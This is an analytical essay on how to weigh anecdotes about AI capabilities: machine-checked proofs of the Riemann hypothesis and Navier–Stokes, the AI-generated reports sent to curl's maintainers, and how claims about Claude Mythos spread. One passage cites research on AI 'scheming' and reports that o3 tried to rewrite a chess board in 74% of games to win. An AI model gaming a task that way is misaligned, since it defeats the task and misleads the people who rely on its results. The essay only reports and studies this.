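The computer check shows that the theorem is true, but people must rely on Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. He writes that he guided them to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and others disagree about the credit. The best-supported existence claim is that Claude and an expert number theorist could prove the Riemann hypothesis together in autumn 2026. A company can't infer from this what Claude would do with a less gifted partner.

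People also disagree about how much such a proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which this one has not yet done. Their objection concerns the result's value to mathematicians, and the result is still strong evidence of what AI can help produce.

It is harder to know how far the ability extends to other work. Lean can reject a wrong proof without anybody reading it, so an AI system can try many times with little human effort. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. The agent solved 9 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures about number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem. Work that is easy to check is also easier for an AI system to do successfully. The most credible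 anecdotes therefore come disproportionately from work that suits AI, and models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

Even within mathematics, people can read too much into one success. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, bettors went from giving a 5% chance to giving a more than 50% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, before 2028. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

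Most practical work can only be partly checked. Comparing the rebuilt billing system's invoices with the old system's would catch many errors, but it would give little evidence of whether a thief could break in or whether engineers will be able to change the system next year.

A verified success also doesn't show how much a success costs on average, because failed projects cost money too. The $100,000 for the HAWK attack covers only a project that worked. If one such project in five works, an organisation should expect to spend about $500,000 per successful attack. Anthropic's post lists further results on other ciphers, some of them minor, but does not give the number of ciphers on which Claude found nothing.

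Some failed AI attempts at the Riemann hypothesis are public. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one that failed in August but made progress on a related problem. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes a hobby project in which an AI agent completed more than 200 research cycles over six months without finding a proof. Nobody knows how many other people tried the problem with AI and published nothing.

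## Unreported failures and the missing count of attempts

Someone who fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis with an AI agent may write about it, but when an attempt at ordinary work fails, people usually close the window and do the job by hand. Many of these failures are forgotten before anyone decides what to post, so it is hard to find out how many attempts were made for each reported success.

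Anecdotes are skewed first by who tries the tools. People who pay for the newest agent and spend their evenings learning to use it probably get better results than most programmers would. An engineer who gave up on AI tools in 2024 hasn't tried this year's models, so her opinion of them is based on older ones. People who do try the tools also choose which jobs to give them. If an engineer gives an agent the ten jobs out of a hundred that look most suitable, and nine go well, she has learned that it does well on jobs like those ten, but not how it would do on the other ninety.

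People also choose when to stop. Suppose an agent succeeds at a job in one attempt out of five, and everyone tries up to five times, stopping at the first success. About 67% of them will succeed, so if each person reports only the final outcome, a success rate of 20% per attempt looks like 67%. Stopping early produces the opposite error. If everyone quits after one attempt, 80% of them will conclude that the agent can't do the job.

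A failure can even be reported as a success. Lampa compares the way people judge AI online to HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. An engineer might ask for a billing system that handles refunds, get one that doesn't, and post about how good the screens look. If ten unrelated things about the output could each impress her with a 10% chance, at least one will do so about 65% of the time. Lampa doesn't object to exploring for interesting results, as long as somebody then tests them properly.

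Posting is only the last of these filters. Even if every user published every final result, outsiders would not know about the jobs nobody tried, or about the four failures before a success, unless users had kept count.

### A project that publishes its bad reports

curl is a free program and software library for moving data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and its maintainers estimate that there are about thirty billion installations. Anyone can send them a report of a suspected security flaw, so they see failures that the senders would never have posted. They also publish them. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, explains the rule in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the archive of his blog: every report must become public once the team has dealt with it, whether or not it was correct.

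The curl project began paying bounties for genuine flaws in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, meaning worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine. Many of the other bad submissions looked like human work, though he often suspected AI there too. One report on his list of slop, marked critical, warned that the code changes for a known flaw were visible on the internet, which is true of all curl's code changes because the project is open source.

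Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Only 5% of reports identified a genuine flaw, so the team had to read about twenty reports for each one it found, which took between 30 and 240 person-hours. A post by the person whose AI tool found the genuine flaw would not include those hours.

Stenberg also credits AI code analysers, mainly from the companies ZeroPath and AISLE, with several hundred bug fixes in curl that same year, 2025. A maintainer could truthfully have posted then either that AI reports were garbage or that AI had helped fix hundreds of bugs.

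The project closed the bounty at the end of January 2026, and the reports improved from March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. He asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same change, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. He called the poll unscientific. People from projects that had noticed no change also had less reason to answer.

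The end of the bounty could by itself have tripled the share of good reports from 5% to 15%, even without better models, because people no longer had a reason to send in anything that might pay. It is much less likely to have doubled the number of reports or produced so many real flaws. The project published nine vulnerabilities in 2025, whereas Stenberg counted 81 that it had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, as many as the bounty had turned up in about six years. Either the tools had become much better or far more people were using them on curl, and probably both.

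curl's figures can't separate the two, because Stenberg can count reports but not attempts. Countless people and AI systems probe the code every day, writes Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, but he doesn't know how many or who they are. Somebody who scans curl and finds nothing sends him nothing, and a careful researcher throws out her false alarms before she writes to him. The figures can't support an uplift claim either. By October 2026 every report of the previous few months had involved AI, which left no reports from people working without it to compare them with.

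In July 2026 curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg believes one arrived at his private address, and he ignored it. The scanning presumably continued, so the gap in reports from July 1 until August doesn't show that AI became worse at finding vulnerabilities.

### The scan that found one flaw

The best-known anecdote about AI and curl is sceptical. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg describes a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK attack. Anthropic had restricted the model in April because of its hacking ability. It offered Stenberg access through the Linux Foundation, but the access kept being delayed, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results.

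The report arrived on May 6. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl security team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty further bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

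People disagreed about what this result meant. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that many in the industry attributed it to curl's robust security rather than to a weakness in the model.

Readers need to know the number of attempts behind a story like this as much as behind a success story. This story covers one scan of one program, as Stenberg pointed out. The program was also an unusual choice for a test, because AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already searched it with AI, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. If Mythos had gone first, it would probably have found some of those bugs. Stenberg expected projects that had never used such tools to find huge numbers of flaws with Mythos or one of its rivals. The single flaw found in curl therefore doesn't show that a company's unsearched code has few flaws.

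The people who credited curl's robustness were only partly right, though. Stenberg replied in a later blog post, *The pressure*, that curl's condition was the result of decades of work and that it still had security problems. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record according to AISLE (2026), and the two after that fixed 9 and 22. Mythos had found one of these 49 in May. Some of the others may have entered the code later, but at least one was already there, since AISLE describes it as the oldest security issue ever reported in curl.

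So the scan missed things, but that doesn't settle how good the model is, because a different search with the same model might have gone better. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the code has no flaws. On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then ran its own system, and the next day he counted 29 reports from the company. These led to six CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a victory for AISLE, which published his account and sells the system. A security firm that had searched curl that week and found nothing would very likely not have written about it. Still, the six flaws were real, and AISLE reported them just after two good tools had found nothing more.

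In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the first curl flaw that Stenberg's team had rated HIGH since October 2023. It was a memory error in the handling of HTTP/2, a web protocol, and in rare circumstances a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The May report had covered HTTP/2 and listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so if the error was already in the code, Mythos had missed it. Tong found it with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. The service uses Mythos and other Claude models, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*.

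### Forty-five findings from one email

curl joined the OSS Scanner programme at the end of October. On November 5, an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities. It came from the scanner, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, doesn't think Anthropic has said exactly which model the service uses. Nobody outside the company can therefore treat the batch as a second test of Mythos.

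Anthropic's email rated one finding as medium severity and 44 as low. The curl team confirmed five of the 45 (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Whether this was a good result depends on what counts as a success. The 11% is below curl's average for 2026, but 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified a real problem. Stenberg called the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The project had also recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. An enthusiast could cite the 91% and a critic the 11%, both from the complete record, so knowing the number of attempts doesn't help much until people agree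 on how to define success.

The timing of a count matters too. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, noted on November 9 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anyone who assumed that the other 15 were vulnerabilities would have calculated a success rate of 44%. Nine days later, the curl team had reviewed all 45 reports and rejected 40.

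VulnCheck also counted Anthropic's findings across all software. Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and claimed that 94.2% of those assessed were true positives. Only 7,349 were public, and 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 1% of the findings. It would be unfair to treat that 1% as a success rate, because many findings are still waiting for a maintainer to review them. However, outsiders can't verify the 94.2% figure.

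Smaller batches at curl have had similar results. The first and third rows below come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, and his letter of June 12.

| Where the findings came from | Findings | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary week of reports, April 2026 | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| The Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| A week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 (5%) at the time of the letter |
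| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) |

The scan that Stenberg took as evidence of hype has the best rate in the table, but it had only five findings, so one more confirmation would have doubled the rate. The 5% is probably harsh, since the June list contained issues of varying severity. None of these rates reflects the flaws that a search missed, and a tool can get a very good rate by reporting only its most likely findings.

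### Striking moments from a long record

Failures can also disappear within one person's own notes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how this misled researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper compares their work with research on whether AI systems "scheme", which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from them.

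Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers at the time watched their animals for long stretches and wrote down the most impressive moments, but they didn't count the unimpressive ones or work out how often an apt combination would occur by chance. If Washoe had made 100 random pairs of signs a day, she would have signed "water" and then "bird" about twice a year. She would seldom have done it in front of a swan, but a fitting pair for any other new object would have delighted her trainers just as much.

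Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim, to the African jungle as an interpreter. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and after many hours of watching the videos, he saw that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

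A programmer with a year of saved conversations with an AI model is in a similar position to the Gardners, except that she has the full record and could go back and count. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. They cite a paper reporting that AI models "often" hack the game when they play chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. An example from either model would look much the same, but the count supports the claim about o3 and undermines the one about DeepSeek R1.

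The comparison with apes fits some AI anecdotes better than others. Nobody could go back and test what Washoe meant by "water bird", but anyone with enough computing power can run the attack on HAWK.

### Right once and right every time

Even a complete record can look very different depending on whether people count the best result or require every result to be good. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four closely related versions.

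The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the Google researchers gave credit for a family if at least one of four answers was right, these models scored 100%. When they required consistently correct answers across a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that fall would be expected even if mistakes were random, because a model that gets each question right 97% of the time would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

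The gap was large among weaker models. The least consistent of 12 representative models met the stricter standard in 18.6% of families, yet all 12 got at least one answer right in more than 98% of families. A user who asks four times and posts the best answer will therefore nearly always post a correct one, and her readers can't tell from it which of these models she used.

Kelly and colleagues call the best a model can do its ceiling and what it does reliably its floor. The ceiling matters most when one success is enough, as when an attacker needs one working method or a mathematician using Lean needs one correct proof. The floor matters more for a billing system, which has to charge every customer correctly. At 97% accuracy, a company with 10,000 customers would send 300 wrong bills a month.

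The 85.8% does not estimate how consistent these models are in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions partly for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model get them wrong. People like to post failures of this kind. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A firm that uses AI only for written work would probably see fewer of these mistakes than one that uses it to read photographs.

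## Human help, spending and disputed credit

Even a complete count of attempts doesn't show how much of the work people did. "The AI did it" could mean that someone typed one sentence and got back a finished proof, or that specialists steered a model for months and threw away most of what it wrote.

The head of engineering who posted about her billing system could have left out any of these contributions:

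- Choosing the problem. She may have picked billing because she could tell that an agent would cope with it.
- Supplying the key idea. Jaana Dogan's one-hour result at Google depended on a prompt containing the best ideas from a year of work.
- Building the software around the model. A model on its own only produces text, so somebody has to give it a way to read files, run tests and see the errors.
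- Discarding bad outputs. An engineer who deletes three useless versions and keeps the fourth did some of the work that made the result good.
- Checking the result. Until someone compares the new invoices with the old ones, nobody knows whether the agent succeeded.
- Paying for many runs. A company that can afford 500 attempts may get a result that a lone programmer with the same model never will.

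People often leave out these details without meaning to mislead. An engineer who has used agents for a year may steer them without noticing, just as Nim Chimpsky's trainers unknowingly cued the chimpanzee.

### What security teams had to add

In May 2026, several companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a comparable OpenAI model, said they consistently got the best results when experienced security researchers guided the models and checked their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, found 75 bugs with the Anthropic and OpenAI models, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month. About 30% of the findings across its products were false positives, though that share fell as the company taught the model about the systems it was searching.

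If the 75 are all real bugs, a 30% false-positive rate means that the models produced about 107 findings and people rejected 32 of them. Each of curl's reviewers spent between half an hour and three hours on a report, so at that rate one person would need roughly 50 to 320 hours to review all 107. A big company can spare the staff time, and 70% of the findings being real is far better than the 5% that curl's maintainers were getting in 2025. But a company with nobody who can tell the 75 real bugs from the 32 false positives wouldn't know which findings to act on.

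Cisco, which makes network equipment, was harsher, writing that a frontier model's claims about vulnerabilities are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Its researchers got better results by telling the system to make each claim checkable and then verify it than by telling it to be more careful. This approach moves some of the checking from people to software, but Cisco's staff had to work out the instructions.

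XBOW, a start-up that uses AI to test its customers' defences by attacking them, called Mythos "extremely powerful" for auditing source code. It found the model weaker at confirming that an attack would work, and said it sometimes overstated a finding's practical significance. "A model is a brain without a body," wrote Albert Ziegler, its head of AI. XBOW sells roughly what Ziegler says a model lacks, so it benefits if customers believe that a model alone isn't enough. Its complaint is still credible, because curl's maintainers, who had nothing to sell, also rejected most of the vulnerabilities Mythos reported to them.

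### Better models or bigger budgets

Spending can be harder to notice than human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that the number of High or Critical vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations then exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May.

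Some of the increase may be due to higher spending rather than the new model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them as much. Suppose an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of searching. An organisation that raises its budget from $100,000 to $360,000 would go from 10 flaws to 36, an increase of 260%, without a better model. In practice the easy flaws are found first, so the budget would have to grow by more than 260% to produce the same increase. Glasswing's partners presumably also had more staff looking at the results.

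Epoch AI cites two pieces of evidence that older models were already good at finding security flaws. First, the security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and AISLE sells a rival system. Second, Mythos found little when it scanned curl after other AI tools had searched the code, but curl is only one program.

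Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that nobody can tell from public evidence how much better it is than earlier models on a fixed budget. Epoch AI doesn't claim that the improvement was zero, and it sees clearer gains in avoiding false positives and judging severity, and a large gain in exploiting flaws once someone has found them. The obvious test would be to give an old model and a new one the same code, budget and reviewers, and count the confirmed flaws.

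A software company deciding how quickly to fix its products can mostly ignore whether better models or bigger budgets are exposing its flaws. The flaws are being found several times faster than last year, and the company has to patch them either way. The distinction matters to a forecaster who wants to extend the trend into 2027, because model improvement and budget growth may not continue at the same rate.

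### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 more. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Weil was amplifying a more careful post by the mathematician Mark Sellke that described the ten problems as "listed as open".

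Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site counted a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved these. Weil deleted the post.

So the key ideas had come from other mathematicians, sometimes long before. The evidence supported only a smaller existence claim, that GPT-5 could find papers the keeper of the list had missed. That is useful to anyone searching a large literature, but it is a different ability from solving the problems. A computer check of the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

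AI has since solved major open problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture in geometry, in response to what Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes as a straightforward query. Anyone who still cites the 2025 episode to show that AI can only look things up is relying on an anecdote about an old model. The episode is still a good example of how "listed as open" can become "previously unsolved" in a single retelling.

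### Ten results and the work behind them

Disputes over OpenAI's mathematics in 2026 have mostly been about how much credit other people deserved. At the start of August, the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes, at roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI said that its system had generated the mathematical arguments and that claiming human authorship of such proofs would be misleading.

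The price excludes salaries and the cost of any problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, wrote that the number of failures had not been reported. He also understood the $2,000 as an upper limit for each problem, which would make the total up to ten times higher.

OpenAI originally announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Two groups of mathematicians objected, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack together in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument that OpenAI had presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper he co-wrote.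 In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* (Miller, 2026), he said he was deeply impressed by the advance but complained about the missing credit. He later told Scientific American that the pattern looked deliberate and pointed to research misconduct.

The other objection concerned a question about groups, the algebraic structures used to study symmetry. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned by the result until he read it as closely as he would a human's paper. He and his colleagues found that its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he faulted the company for ignoring them in its publicity.

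OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress and promised small updates to the paper. It said it took responsibility for the results' correctness, which Miller and Fournier-Facio were not disputing. Their evidence mainly affects what a reader should conclude about the model's abilities. Combining two recent papers in a way experts had missed is impressive, but it suggests a different skill from making progress on a question that had stumped experts for ten years.

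In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts and this time disclosed how many problems it had tried. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the results fell into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about 9% of the problems, if each group corresponds to one problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean helps with such errors, which are a separate issue from credit. By the day of the Riemann announcement in November, several AI results had needed retractions, but none of those had a Lean certificate, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

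### Who solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen if a smooth force acts on the fluid. The company had checked the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote to Levent Alpöge that a model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working with Alpöge on related problems, says this turned out to be untrue. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both accounts, along with Bubeck's reply that nobody on his team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.

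OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) helps reconcile the two accounts. On September 1, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents took 50 hours to settle a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof, 88 hours after the start, had about 10,000 agents working at once. A different model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

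The staff may have supplied no mathematics, but they chose the problems, built the system, moved the agents around and decided which lines of work to combine. They also had a very large budget. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million worth, were for Navier–Stokes. Bubeck's own estimate was several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

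Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians outside OpenAI, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. They had developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had used it on a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too irregular for the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to find a similar construction with a smooth force, and both OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on the earlier work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also describes the proof as the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

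The most bitter disagreement is over whether Buckmaster and Alpöge also contributed without knowing it. In August they had proved, with help from Claude and Codex, that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and they had put their drafts into Codex throughout. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those drafts, and says he got no answer. He also said he didn't know whether their data had played any part. OpenAI acknowledges that it started work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it later traced those rumours to the pair. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and it recognises that they were first to prove the Euler result with a force. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule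 this out.

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof was quite different, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The similarity is fairly weak evidence of a leak. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, so a capable system could well have taken the same route by itself.

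The Lean check can't show where the proof's ideas came from, because it only tests whether the proof is right, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. The agents' logs and the rules on which user data OpenAI could train on would be much better evidence. The two sides also disagree about what Bubeck said in private about Alpöge's authorship, and The Next Web notes that no independent process has tested either account.

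The rumour itself was a kind of help, because hearing that somebody has solved a problem suggests that it is within reach, which makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it. Willison compares this with computer security, where people can now set agents to search for a flaw as soon as they hear that one exists. The rumour was wrong in its details, since Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved a Millennium problem, but OpenAI still started looking because of it.

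### When the human share hardly matters

Discounting a result because people helped the model is sometimes a mistake. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that hostile hackers won't have the same difficulty learning to use these models, because they already understand how attacks work. A government worried about such hackers should ask what the model can do when a skilled person uses it. It is little comfort that an expert checked the output, since an attacker can do that too. The researcher who guided Mythos to the HAWK attack wasn't even an expert in that kind of cryptography.

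The same goes for money if the people in question have plenty of it. The Navier–Stokes effort cost a few million dollars, which most mathematics departments can't afford but a government or a large company can. Lack of access can be a bigger obstacle than lack of money. OpenAI used an internal model, so no outside mathematician could have repeated the work in September at any price.

How much of the work people did matters a great deal when the question is whether AI lets non-experts do what only experts could do before, or whether a firm can manage without its experts. Palo Alto Networks' 75 bugs, for example, don't show that the company could manage without the people who rejected the other findings.

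An existence claim can be true despite heavy human help, as long as it mentions that help. For example, it may be false that a model proved a result alone but true that it proved the result with 10,000 agents, a staff to direct them and several million dollars. Human help undermines frequency claims more easily. If people picked suitable problems and rescued failing runs, the success rate depends on both the people and the model, and another team may do much worse.

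An uplift claim can also be valid despite human help, because human work is part of what it covers, but it must include the hours spent on prompting, checking and repair.

A claim that AI improved between two dates is credible only if human help and spending stayed about the same, or if someone can correct for the change. Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work comes closer to meeting this condition than Glasswing does. The same two people worked on the same family of problems, and Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the year until the breakthrough in August. Better models are a plausible reason for the breakthrough, but by then the two mathematicians had also spent most of a year learning the problem.

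## How companies, the press and critics amplify reports

Kevin Weil misdescribed GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems in a single retelling. The claims about Claude Mythos Preview went through many more retellings, by Anthropic on its launch page and by reporters, officials and critics.

Anthropic published two documents about Mythos on April 7, 2026. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities," including some in every leading browser and operating system. It adds that AI models can now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The other document, written for security researchers, is much longer and more careful.

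### What Anthropic had checked

Mythos had produced thousands of reports and rated the severity of each flaw itself. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of these reports, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. If the remaining reports held up equally well, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The "thousands" on the launch page therefore depended partly on extrapolating from the 198 reviewed reports.

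The sample of 198 reports is large enough that, if Anthropic had picked them at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 84% and 93%. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the contractors first, and people may agree more easily about a glaring flaw than about a borderline one. Anthropic was also paying the contractors. It wasn't paying the maintainers of curl, who confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported to them.

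Critics complained that the launch came without a list of the flaws, a breakdown by severity or a false-positive rate. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the list, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial substitute, they published hashes of some reports and exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing the document changes the string. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash from April. A match would prove that Anthropic had the document in April, but no one can use this method to check the thousands of findings without a hash.

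The complaint about false positives was partly fair. For memory errors, the program Address Sanitizer can distinguish real flaws from false ones, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They say they have no such near-perfect check for logic flaws, where the code runs without crashing but does something its designers didn't intend, such as letting a stranger log in. They give no overall false-positive rate.

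The technical document does, however, give more information about the number of attempts than most AI anecdotes do. Its best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000, though it also turned up several dozen other findings. They also report that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but hadn't managed to exploit any of them remotely.

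Anthropic also compared Mythos with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same work. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits twice. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, whereas Mythos did so on ten separate targets. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are much better evidence of improvement than a list of striking flaws.

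### How the story changed as it spread

Some reporters made clear who was making the claim. Quartz described a model that "the company says" can find and exploit flaws better than nearly all human researchers. SecurityWeek stated without attribution that Mythos had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Readers of that sentence would not learn that people had checked the severity of only 198.

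The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first results that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, puts quotation marks around a stronger word that isn't in AISI's post. The description is defensible, since Mythos was the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, but readers would reasonably think AISI had chosen the word.

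A month later, the press made a more serious error by reporting a correction as new progress. AISI had published better results from a newer checkpoint, meaning a version of the model saved later in its development. Epoch AI explains that this was the version Anthropic's partners had received on launch day, whereas AISI had run its first tests on an early checkpoint. The April results had therefore understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was launching. But ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* said that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities", and The Decoder reported on a "new Claude Mythos".

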